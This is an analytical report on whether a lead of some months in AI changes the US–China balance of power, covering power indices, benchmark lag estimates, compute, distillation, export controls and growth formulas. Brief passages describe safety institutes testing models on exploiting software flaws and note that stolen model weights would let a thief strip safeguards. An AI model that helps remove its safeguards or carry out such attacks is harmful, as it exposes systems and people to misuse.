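# Whether a limited lead in AI shifts the balance of power between states

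## What counts as an AI lead and as a shift in power

The balance of power is how states compare in their ability to get their way with one another and to resist. New technology has changed it many times, and since the late 2010s scholars and governments have been asking whether artificial intelligence (AI) will too. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China. Concretely, if one state's best AI is six months ahead of its rival's, what can that state do that it could not do before, and for how long?

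Whether a lead in AI shifts power depends largely on what the AI is good for. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. At that pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress in finding submarines, which would matter to any navy. If the same six months bring only a somewhat better program for drafting reports, the rival loses little by waiting. Even in the submarine case, the leading state gains no military advantage until it builds the sensors and puts them in the water, and by then the rival may have the same AI.

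Writers on the subject also write about different kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, though definitions vary. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that its author calls speculative, includes the automation of physical labour as well as cognitive work in the transition to AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) places narrow systems built for a single task at one end of a continuum and superintelligent AGI at the other, with "transformative AI" somewhere between. It then focuses only on narrow systems, which Horowitz thought most likely to matter to armed forces over the next two decades. Eight years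 later, Pruet and colleagues write about general systems and observe that these are taking over specialised functions. Horowitz's prediction about which kind of AI militaries would adopt has therefore aged less well than his account of how they adopt new technology.

### Leads in models, compute, adoption and military use

People usually use "AI lead" to mean a lead in models. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a capability lead is the gap between one state's best AI and its rival's, stated in months or as a ratio of measured capability. A state can also lead in compute, the chips and computing capacity that train and run the models; in adoption, the spread of AI through its firms, government and armed forces; and in military use, the AI its forces have fielded and know how to fight with.

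A state can easily lead in AI models and still trail in using them. In a hypothetical case, the leader has a new model in month 0 and the rival matches it in month 6. The leader's bureaucracy needs 24 months to put the model to work and the rival's needs 12, so the leader is ready in month 24 and the rival in month 18. The leader is then six months behind in use despite its six-month lead in models. The lead that counts in the field is the lead in models plus the rival's adoption delay minus the leader's, which can be negative even when the lead in models is positive.

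The state that invents a military technology may not be the one that uses it best. Horowitz recounts that Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships and saw the carrier as a base for planes that would spot targets for those battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. Several of the national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed expect the same pattern with AI. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. These are the judgements of a few experienced people, not measurements, but they agree with decades of research on military innovation that Horowitz reviews.

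Compute without adoption has a similar problem. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) dedicated to AI, enough to produce in a day several times the text of all the books ever written. Their company sells this output, but they concede that it has not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power, either because the models are not good enough or because nobody has found the right way to use them.

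A state that leads in compute still depends on other countries for it. Forethought points out that no single country can make semiconductors on its own without a large short-term loss of productivity, and that the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chipmaking machines. A lead in models can also shrink while the lead in compute stays the same. Forethought gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which it says came from copying and improving on training techniques that US companies had developed.

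Military uses of AI may follow a different pattern, depending on where the technology comes from. Horowitz argues that if the useful algorithms are very similar to commercial ones, they will spread quickly to armed forces everywhere and being first will be worth little. If they come from closed defence research, rivals will find them harder to copy and the first to field them will keep an advantage for longer. He leaves open which will happen.

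It is therefore risky to treat any one number as "the AI lead". Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that spending, a popular proxy for military power, measures inputs rather than capability, because cost overruns and corruption raise spending without adding capability. Total AI investment has the same problem. Kitchen also asks whether rank, the size of the gap or the distance from the frontier matters in a given field of competition. For AI, the answer probably differs by use. Whoever first finds a flaw in a rival's network can exploit it while the flaw lasts, even with a lead of days, whereas a factory using last year's model is only slightly less productive than one using this year's.

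### Gross and net measures of power

Judging whether a lead has shifted the balance requires a measure of each state's power. International relations scholars have mostly counted resources. Gross measures add up everything a state has or produces. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the most common, and population is the simplest. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) averages a state's share of the world total in six categories: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Because the index counts totals, a populous state scores high even if each person produces little, and China ranks above the United States.

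Michael Beckley objected to this in *The Power of Nations* (2018) because gross figures leave out what a state must spend on feeding, housing and policing its own people before it can spend anything on influencing others. He proposed measuring net resources, or what remains after those costs. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholars' discussion of his book, describes his full method as a balance sheet of assets and liabilities. His shortcut is to multiply GDP by GDP per head, using GDP per head as a proxy for how efficiently a state turns output into usable power. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who thought that a nation's strength lay in some combination of the two measures.

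If Y is GDP and N is population, the shortcut is

Y × (Y / N) = Y² / N.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts 2026 output of $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, at market exchange rates. These forecasts are from its October *World Economic Outlook* (2026), as listed by country in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The IMF gives the US population as 342.9 million, and *United States vs China*, a comparison built on World Bank data, gives China's as 1,409 million. Output per head is therefore about $95,200 in the United States and $15,300 in China.

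Economies can be compared at purchasing power parity (PPP) as well as at market exchange rates. PPP adjusts for differences in what the same goods and services cost in each country. On that basis, China's economy has been larger than that of the United States since 2014. Statistics Times' *GDP of United States*, using IMF forecasts for 2025, puts US output at 30.62 trillion international dollars and China's 10.4 trillion higher. The table combines these figures, with the United States set at 100 on each measure.

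| Measure | United States | China | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 411 | China |
| GDP at PPP, 2025 | 100 | 134 | China |
| GDP at market rates, 2026 | 100 | 66 | United States |
| GDP × GDP per head at PPP, 2025 | 100 | 44 | United States |
| GDP × GDP per head at market rates, 2026 | 100 | 11 | United States |

Depending on the measure, China is either a third larger than the United States or about a tenth of its size. The American advantage in net resources is about 2.3 to 1 at purchasing power parity and 9.4 to 1 at market exchange rates. Parity is better for valuing soldiers' pay and equipment made at home, while market rates are better for what a state must buy abroad.

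By this formula, China, with four times as many people, would need an economy about twice the size of the American one to match the United States in net resources. Measured at purchasing power parity, its economy is 1.34 times the size of the American one.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the index. It assumes that output per head tracks the costs a state has to bear, and that multiplying GDP by output per head, rather than subtracting those costs, is the right way to allow for them. A country that lost half its people but kept its output would double its score. That is hard to believe in general, although this case would arise if machines replaced the missing workers. The index also magnifies errors in GDP because it squares GDP. Kitchen recalls that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 percent overnight in 2014 because statisticians updated their method. On Beckley's index, Nigeria's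 power would have more than tripled.

Kitchen goes further and considers any single score for national power a category mistake, because armies, money and diplomatic skill do not convert freely into one another and because power exists only between particular actors over a particular matter. The United States had far more of nearly every resource than North Vietnam and still did not get what it wanted. Kitchen would not conclude that the United States was the weaker party, since power is a capacity that gives a state only a chance of prevailing. But he also distinguishes power from resources, which make it more likely in some settings and not in others.

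This seems right, but Beckley's index can still serve a modest purpose, which is to gauge how much a state has to draw on over decades. It is useful for AI because it gives more weight to growth in output per head than to growth from adding people. If AI raises a country's output by 10 percent with no change in population, the index rises by 21 percent, because it multiplies total output by output per head and both have grown. If the same growth came from adding people at the same output per head, the index would rise by only 10 percent.

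### A temporary edge, a lasting shift and dominance

The possible effects of an AI lead fall into three grades, depending on what still differs between the two states once the rival's AI is as good as the leader's.

If little is different after the rival catches up, the lead gave a temporary edge, meaning that for a while the leader could do things the rival could not. In Horowitz's account, the machine gun was somewhat like this. It helped the attacker when only one side had it, but once both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. A temporary edge can still matter a great deal to the side without it.

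A shift in power is lasting if the rival, after catching up in AI, is still in a weaker position than it would have held without the leader's head start. Britain's industrial revolution is a large example. Forethought cites an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world GDP, and Britain kept the resulting position for generations after other countries began to build factories. A short lead could also cause a lasting shift if the leader uses it well, for instance to win a war or to write rules that others then find hard to abandon. Kitchen notes that dominant states have tried to write such rules after major wars.

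A lasting gain should count as a shift in power only if it is large enough to change what one state can get the other to accept, because almost any head start has some lasting effect. Suppose AI raises annual growth from 2 percent to 10 percent and the leader gets it six months early. By the time the rival gets it, the leader's economy has gained about 4 percent on the rival's. If both then grow at the same rate, that gain is permanent. On Beckley's index it comes to 8 percent, which is too small to notice in a ratio that ranges from 2.3 to 9.4 depending on the exchange rate used. The example also assumes equal growth after the rival catches up. Followers often grow faster than pioneers because copying is cheaper than discovery, and in that case even the 4 percent gain disappears.

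A shift in power amounts to dominance when the rival can no longer restore the balance by its own efforts or refuse the leader on the matters it cares about most. A state can reach dominance economically through what RAND, an American research organisation, calls decisive economic advantage, in which feedback makes an initial lead grow until the follower cannot recover.

The most extreme form of dominance is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage in 2014. Forethought quotes his definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This requires much more than dominance over one rival, since the state must be able to prevail over everyone at once. It is also a capacity in Kitchen's sense, so a state could have it without using it. Forethought argues that a state might reach it without attacking anybody,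 by outgrowing all other economies combined, though most people picture it as military. Forethought thinks the economic route is likely to work only if the leader makes a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading abroad.

### From capability to influence over a rival

A better model changes the balance of power only after several steps, and a lead can run out at any of them. The model has to be built, and then firms, ministries and armed forces have to adopt it, which means changing how they work. Adoption then has to raise economic output, make forces fight better, or both. Horowitz treats these as the two main ways any new technology affects the balance of power, and adds that no state keeps military superiority for long without an economy to support it. Pruet and colleagues add another, a better understanding of what rivals are doing and are about to do, which could help a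 state achieve more with the same economy and forces.

The last step is turning output and force into influence over a rival, and enthusiasts for AI tend to skip it. Sometimes, Kitchen writes, a state need only point out that it has the advantage. In other cases it has to use the advantage, at some harm to itself, against an opponent who may care more about the issue and keep returning to it. Decision-makers often judge their own position correctly but misjudge what they can do with it. Kitchen's example is American control over the world's payment networks. Washington used that control to impose highly coercive sanctions, and other countries began to call for payment systems and reserve currencies that it does not control. A state that used its lead in AI the same way would give its rival the same reason to build its own chips and models.

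## How large the US lead over China is and how China keeps close

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. Evaluators usually estimate the gap by testing both countries' models on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. They then find the older American model that scored about as well as a new Chinese one and count the months between the two release dates.

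Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they are only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas customers can use a closed model only through servers its developer controls. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, while the strongest closed models came from American companies, including OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude, whose lines include Opus, Fable and Mythos).

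### Estimates in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the world's best models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better.

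The size of the lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". The index has a margin of error, so Epoch recalculates it many times on resampled benchmark results and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. That rule favors the open model and gives a lag of four months. If the open model's best-guess score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover.

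The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found a lag at the long end of this range. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Its method comes from school testing. Each model is like a student with an ability θ, each task is like an exam question with a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

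p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates the ability of AI models from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that it performs like GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall and like Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cyber tasks (hacking and related skills). Those dates imply lags of six months overall and four months on cyber tasks.

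Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had previously measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

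Newer results fall towards the upper end of these ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months in cyber, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It also gives a September estimate of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

| Evaluator and date | Follower | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
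| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day | Many public benchmarks | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Visual and spatial reasoning | 7 |
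| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier, not eight. Much of this disagreement probably arises because developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks. CAISI also found almost no gap on some public tests. On one set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. The gap was larger on tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

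CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one test to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch also thinks that open-weight models do worse on private tests, and gives this as a reason its own four-month estimate may be too low.

Some tests are also so easy that the best models answer most of the questions, and a large difference in ability may hardly show. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models trail by only 3 percent, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The estimate comes from LiveBench, a public ranking on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. There is no obvious way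 to convert a 3 percent gap in scores into months. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one set of mathematics problems, 98 percent to 95, but scored 21 percent to Mythos Preview's 57 on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks.

The size of the US lead depends on the task, as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, shows. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. The testers gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own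 choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. K3 scored 32 percent on this benchmark, while The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the leading American models' average at 76.2 percent.

A lag in months measures the age of the American model that China has matched, not how far the frontier has moved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months, but Fable 5 was already at 60. Nobody knows how long a Chinese model will take to get from 51 to 60. UK AISI gives a similar caution about its own figure, a lag of four to seven months behind earlier models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever measured, and the earlier lag does not show how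 soon open-weight models will repeat them.

Open-weight models seem to have been a reasonable proxy for Chinese models so far. In Epoch's data for spring 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Capabilities Index, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, a hosted Chinese model, scored 149.1. The proxy may become less reliable because Chinese companies appear to be keeping more of their best models closed.

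Unreleased models are harder to account for. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, says it is quite possible that China has very good models that it has not shown anyone. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is firmer on the American side, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners when it announced the model in April. Epoch's index covers only models with enough public benchmark results, so it can miss a lead that comes from unreleased models.

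On this evidence, six months is a reasonable central figure for the US lead in general ability in 2026, though the lag is likely longer on unfamiliar or difficult tasks. The trend is less clear. The gap widened slightly on Epoch's general measure and narrowed on UK AISI's cyber measure, but the newest cyber estimate is back near the top of UK AISI's range. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and says the gap could grow to nine. One strong release from either country can move any of these figures by a few months.

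### The gap in compute

The American lead in compute is much larger. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, compares Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, with Huawei, the Chinese technology company. It puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Anthropic takes these figures from "an analysis of Huawei and NVIDIA's roadmaps", whose author it does not name in the text. They are therefore projections from the two companies' product plans, and a delay at either company would change them. Huawei's share can also fall while its output grows. If Nvidia's output triples in a year and Huawei's grows by half, for example, Huawei's share drops from 4 percent to 2 percent.

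The comparison covers one company in each country. Counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would widen the gap, and counting other Chinese chipmakers would narrow it. The comparison also leaves out the American chips that Chinese developers own, smuggle or rent. Anthropic cites a separate study of the total compute available to each country's AI sector, which estimates that the US would have about 11 times as much as China if Washington tightened its restrictions. This ratio is probably more useful, since a developer can train a model on chips from any source. Without tighter restrictions, it would presumably be even lower.

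Even a ratio of 11 to 1 looks hard to reconcile with a lag of half a year. Part of the explanation is that matching an existing model takes far less compute than building the original did. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5 and that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ to train V4 Pro, which CAISI rated about equal to GPT-5. DeepSeek therefore needed about a seventh of the compute, eight months later. The difference is even larger between xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from that December. They are within a point of each other on Epoch's index, but V3.2 took less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, so these ratios may be well off, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to remove the follower's advantage.

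Compute matters after training too, because a company needs chips every time a customer uses its model. A Chinese developer could match an American model's abilities and still lack the chips to serve as many customers. Chinese developers are also short of money. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, although investors raised the company's value from $7 billion to $65 billion in the six months after it listed its shares in January 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030.

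### How a follower closes the gap

Methods are the easiest thing to copy. When a laboratory publishes a training technique, or just shows that a new kind of model works, its rivals can skip many of the experiments that failed. OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024. By the end of January 2025, Epoch AI was describing DeepSeek-R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Companies can slow copying by publishing less, but they cannot sell a model without revealing what it can do, and so which results are worth aiming for. Rivals still need engineers who can work out the missing steps and enough compute to try them.

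A follower can copy a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means sending that model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This can start the day the stronger model goes on sale, and it saves the follower much of the work of producing good training data. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude, Axios reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation contributed, because a model trained on Claude's answers may look much like one trained well by other means.

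American companies try to block distillation by detecting suspicious accounts and hiding the reasoning a model works through before it answers. They can also refuse to sell a model, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview, but then they lose the revenue. Distillation may also transfer some abilities poorly, which The Decoder suggests could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyber attacks than on other work. This is plausible, since an answer gives the result of a long piece of work but little of how the model recovered from its mistakes along the way. American developers also restrict answers about hacking, which would leave a rival less to copy in that field.

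Open weights would spare a rival this work because they contain the whole model, but the leading American companies keep their best models closed. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. The open model scored 9 points lower on Epoch's index, slightly more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Chinese laboratories probably gain more from one another's open weights than from American ones. When DeepSeek publishes a model, anyone, including Moonshot and Z.ai, can study it or build on it at once. A developer can prevent this only by withholding the weights, since it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

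Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same result without the developer's consent. A thief would get the abilities that distillation misses and could remove the safeguards. Theft is the only route that could erase a lead of months in models overnight. But Anthropic attributes China's closeness to distillation and evasion of the chip controls, and does not list stolen weights, which it would have had good reason to mention if it knew of any. The main obstacle to theft is security at the American companies, and a thief would also need chips to run the model. Without the skill and compute to improve the stolen model, the thief would fall behind again as better models were developed.

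Smuggled and rented chips let a follower use the knowledge it already has, but don't add to it. US law restricts the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Renting is simpler than smuggling, because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

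Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese companies. Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models as a result, while data centres elsewhere in Asia have capacity they cannot rent out. If the reports are right, rented chips mattered a good deal, and a government can restrict them faster than it can stop distillation.

The remaining way China keeps close is by using scarce hardware more efficiently. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports DeepSeek's claim that V4.1 Flash needs a quarter of the high-bandwidth memory that its predecessor needed to store intermediate results. This is the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, and it is the scarcest hardware for DeepSeek because China cannot yet make it in large quantities. Prices also suggest that Chinese models are more efficient. UK AISI estimates that one attempt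 at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro also got less far. However, these prices may not reflect the companies' costs, because Chinese companies are in a price war.

Export controls cannot stop Chinese companies from making their models more efficient, but greater efficiency may not close the gap with the US for long. If DeepSeek publishes a technique that halves the compute a model needs, American companies can use it too, on many more chips. Such a technique helps China catch up if Chinese companies keep it secret, or if the extra American chips no longer make models much more capable.

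### Whether tighter controls could secure a longer lead

Anthropic argues that closing these routes could widen the lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. It considers compute the most important input to AI. In its account, China has skilled researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data but cannot make enough good chips, so its laboratories keep up by distilling American models and by smuggling or renting American chips. If the United States stopped both distillation and access to its chips, Chinese developers would have to rely mostly on domestic chips. American companies would meanwhile use their larger supply to run more experiments and, increasingly, to have AI improve AI, which would give them a lead in methods as well. The two measures would also reinforce each other, since distilling a model takes compute.

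In the 2028 scenario Anthropic hopes for, China does not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. The paper recommends more money for enforcement, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, a law clarifying that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, and support for exports of American AI.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Its closed models compete with cheaper Chinese ones, it says that Chinese companies have copied its product, and restrictions on those companies would protect its sales. This is a reason to look for support elsewhere, though it does not make the argument wrong. The paper does not calculate how its proposals would produce a lead of 12 or 24 months, and says only that such a lead "may be possible". The estimate also assumes that enforcement will work, even though Chinese companies found ways around earlier controls.

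Events since May have begun to test the argument, with mixed results. Rules on rented chips became stricter, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware now estimates that the lag could reach nine months, which would be a real change but is still below Anthropic's range. On the index it cites, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model 47, though the publishers had recently changed the index's method. In the same autumn, Bloomberg Intelligence found the smallest gap it had ever recorded. The private tests described above are a reason to trust the larger estimates more. But developers built the models released in September with chips and data they had obtained earlier, so the full effect of the new rules would take longer to appear.

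Critics of export controls think the controls speed up the growth of the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese laboratory that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software. If it can't, it buys from Huawei, which helps fund Huawei's next chip, and it helps find the faults in Huawei's programming tools. In late September DeepSeek said it was working with Huawei on software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and it released part of that software for anyone to use. Bloomberg Intelligence cites such work as one reason for China's progress and doubts that the controls are useful. Washington also loses the power to cut off Chinese developers' chip supply once they have moved to domestic chips.

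Restrictions can also drive away friendly countries. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. Axios reported soon afterwards that the Japanese company Sakana AI was advertising a system that switches between publicly available models, saying it carried no export-control risk.

Anthropic replies that China was already trying to make its own chips. Beijing began its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the export controls, and its chipmakers still lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that getting American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference, and dismissed the worry that imports would slow domestic production. This answers the claim that the controls gave China the goal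 of self-sufficiency, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that they brought Chinese chipmakers customers, which government subsidies alone had not done.

Much of this dispute depends on timing. Chip controls hurt China most in the next few years, while it lacks chips, but they help its chip industry over a longer period. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and armed forces by about 2028, in which case a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the late 2030s would be too late to matter. If the important changes take twenty years, the United States may have given up its leverage over China's chip supply for a lead that was not yet very useful.

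Advocates of a longer lead rarely say how long it has to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be before it could safely slow down. None had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better.

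## How the pace of AI progress changes what a lead of months is worth

The value of a six-month lead depends on how much AI improves in six months. If it improves little, the rival has nearly the same AI as the leader, but if it improves a lot, the rival lacks abilities that the leader has had for half a year and may already have used.

### From months to a capability ratio

Suppose the rival follows the same path as the leader, L months behind. If the leader's capability at time t is C(t), the rival's is C(t − L). When capability doubles every D months, the leader has gone through L/D more doublings than the rival, so the ratio between them is

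C(t) / C(t − L) = 2^(L/D).

The ratio of the leader's AI capability to the rival's depends only on the lag between them and the doubling time, so it stays the same as long as those two do. A four-month lag makes the leader's AI 1.5 times as capable as the rival's if capability doubles every seven months, and twice as capable if it doubles every four months.

Progress may also speed up as AI takes over more of the research that improves it. A simple formula for this is C(t) = k / (T − t), where k is a constant and capability grows without limit as the date T approaches. If the leader has s months left before T, the rival has s + L, and the ratio is

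(s + L) / s = 1 + L/s.

On this path, each doubling takes half the remaining time. The table gives the ratio for lags of four and six months. Six months is a reasonable central estimate of China's lag in 2026.

| Path of progress | 4-month lag | 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Accelerating, 24 months before T | 1.2 | 1.3 |
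| Accelerating, 4 months before T | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Accelerating, 1 month before T | 5.0 | 7.0 |

Two years before T, a given lag produces a smaller ratio on the accelerating path than under steady doubling, because capability still needs another year to double. In the last few months before T, the same lag is worth several times as much.

The formula is useful even if capability never becomes infinite. It has to fail before T, and the simplest way is for progress to hit a ceiling. The leader then stops, and the rival reaches the same ceiling L months later. With a four-month lag, the leader's AI would be at least twice as capable for just under eight months, about half before T and half after. The ratio could peak at 5 or 500, but the leader would have to use its advantage to achieve something lasting within those eight months.

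Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid "intelligence explosion", because months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. In the terms above, he expects s to become small compared with L. He also wants the leader to be able to give up part of its lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months during the explosion. Such a pause would use up a six-month lead if the rival kept going.

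All these ratios assume that the two states are on the same path. If the leader doubles its pace while a rival six months behind keeps to the old one, then a year later the rival will match a leading model that is nine months old. Evaluators would report that the lead had grown by three months, but in those nine months the leader made as much progress as it would have made in 18 at the old pace. Treating L as fixed when D shrinks can cause the opposite error of overstating how much the lead has grown. If faster research also shortens the time a follower needs to repeat the leader's work, L shrinks too, and the ratio may hardly change.

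The formulas also leave out changes in how easily rivals can copy the leader. L would probably grow if American companies kept their best models for their own research, and it would fall to zero if a rival stole the models' weights. Aschenbrenner worries that a rival that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion and overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions.

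Finally, calling one AI system "twice as capable" as another means little unless the measure of capability reflects usefulness. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of accelerating progress, gives the example of chess. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both scales are valid, but they give very different capability ratios for the same two programs.

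### What METR's doubling times measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely used measure whose growth is naturally expressed as a doubling time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

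Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs most models about eight times on each one, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If h is the 50 percent horizon and t is the human time for a task, the chance of success has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In January METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and the new horizons generally fell within the old margins of error.

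METR's early estimate was that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled every seven months. By 2026 the usual estimate was four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts the doubling time at 3.6 months after METR's November update. According to the same report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows by a factor of 3.2 in six months, so a rival six months behind would complete tasks that take a person about a day and a half.

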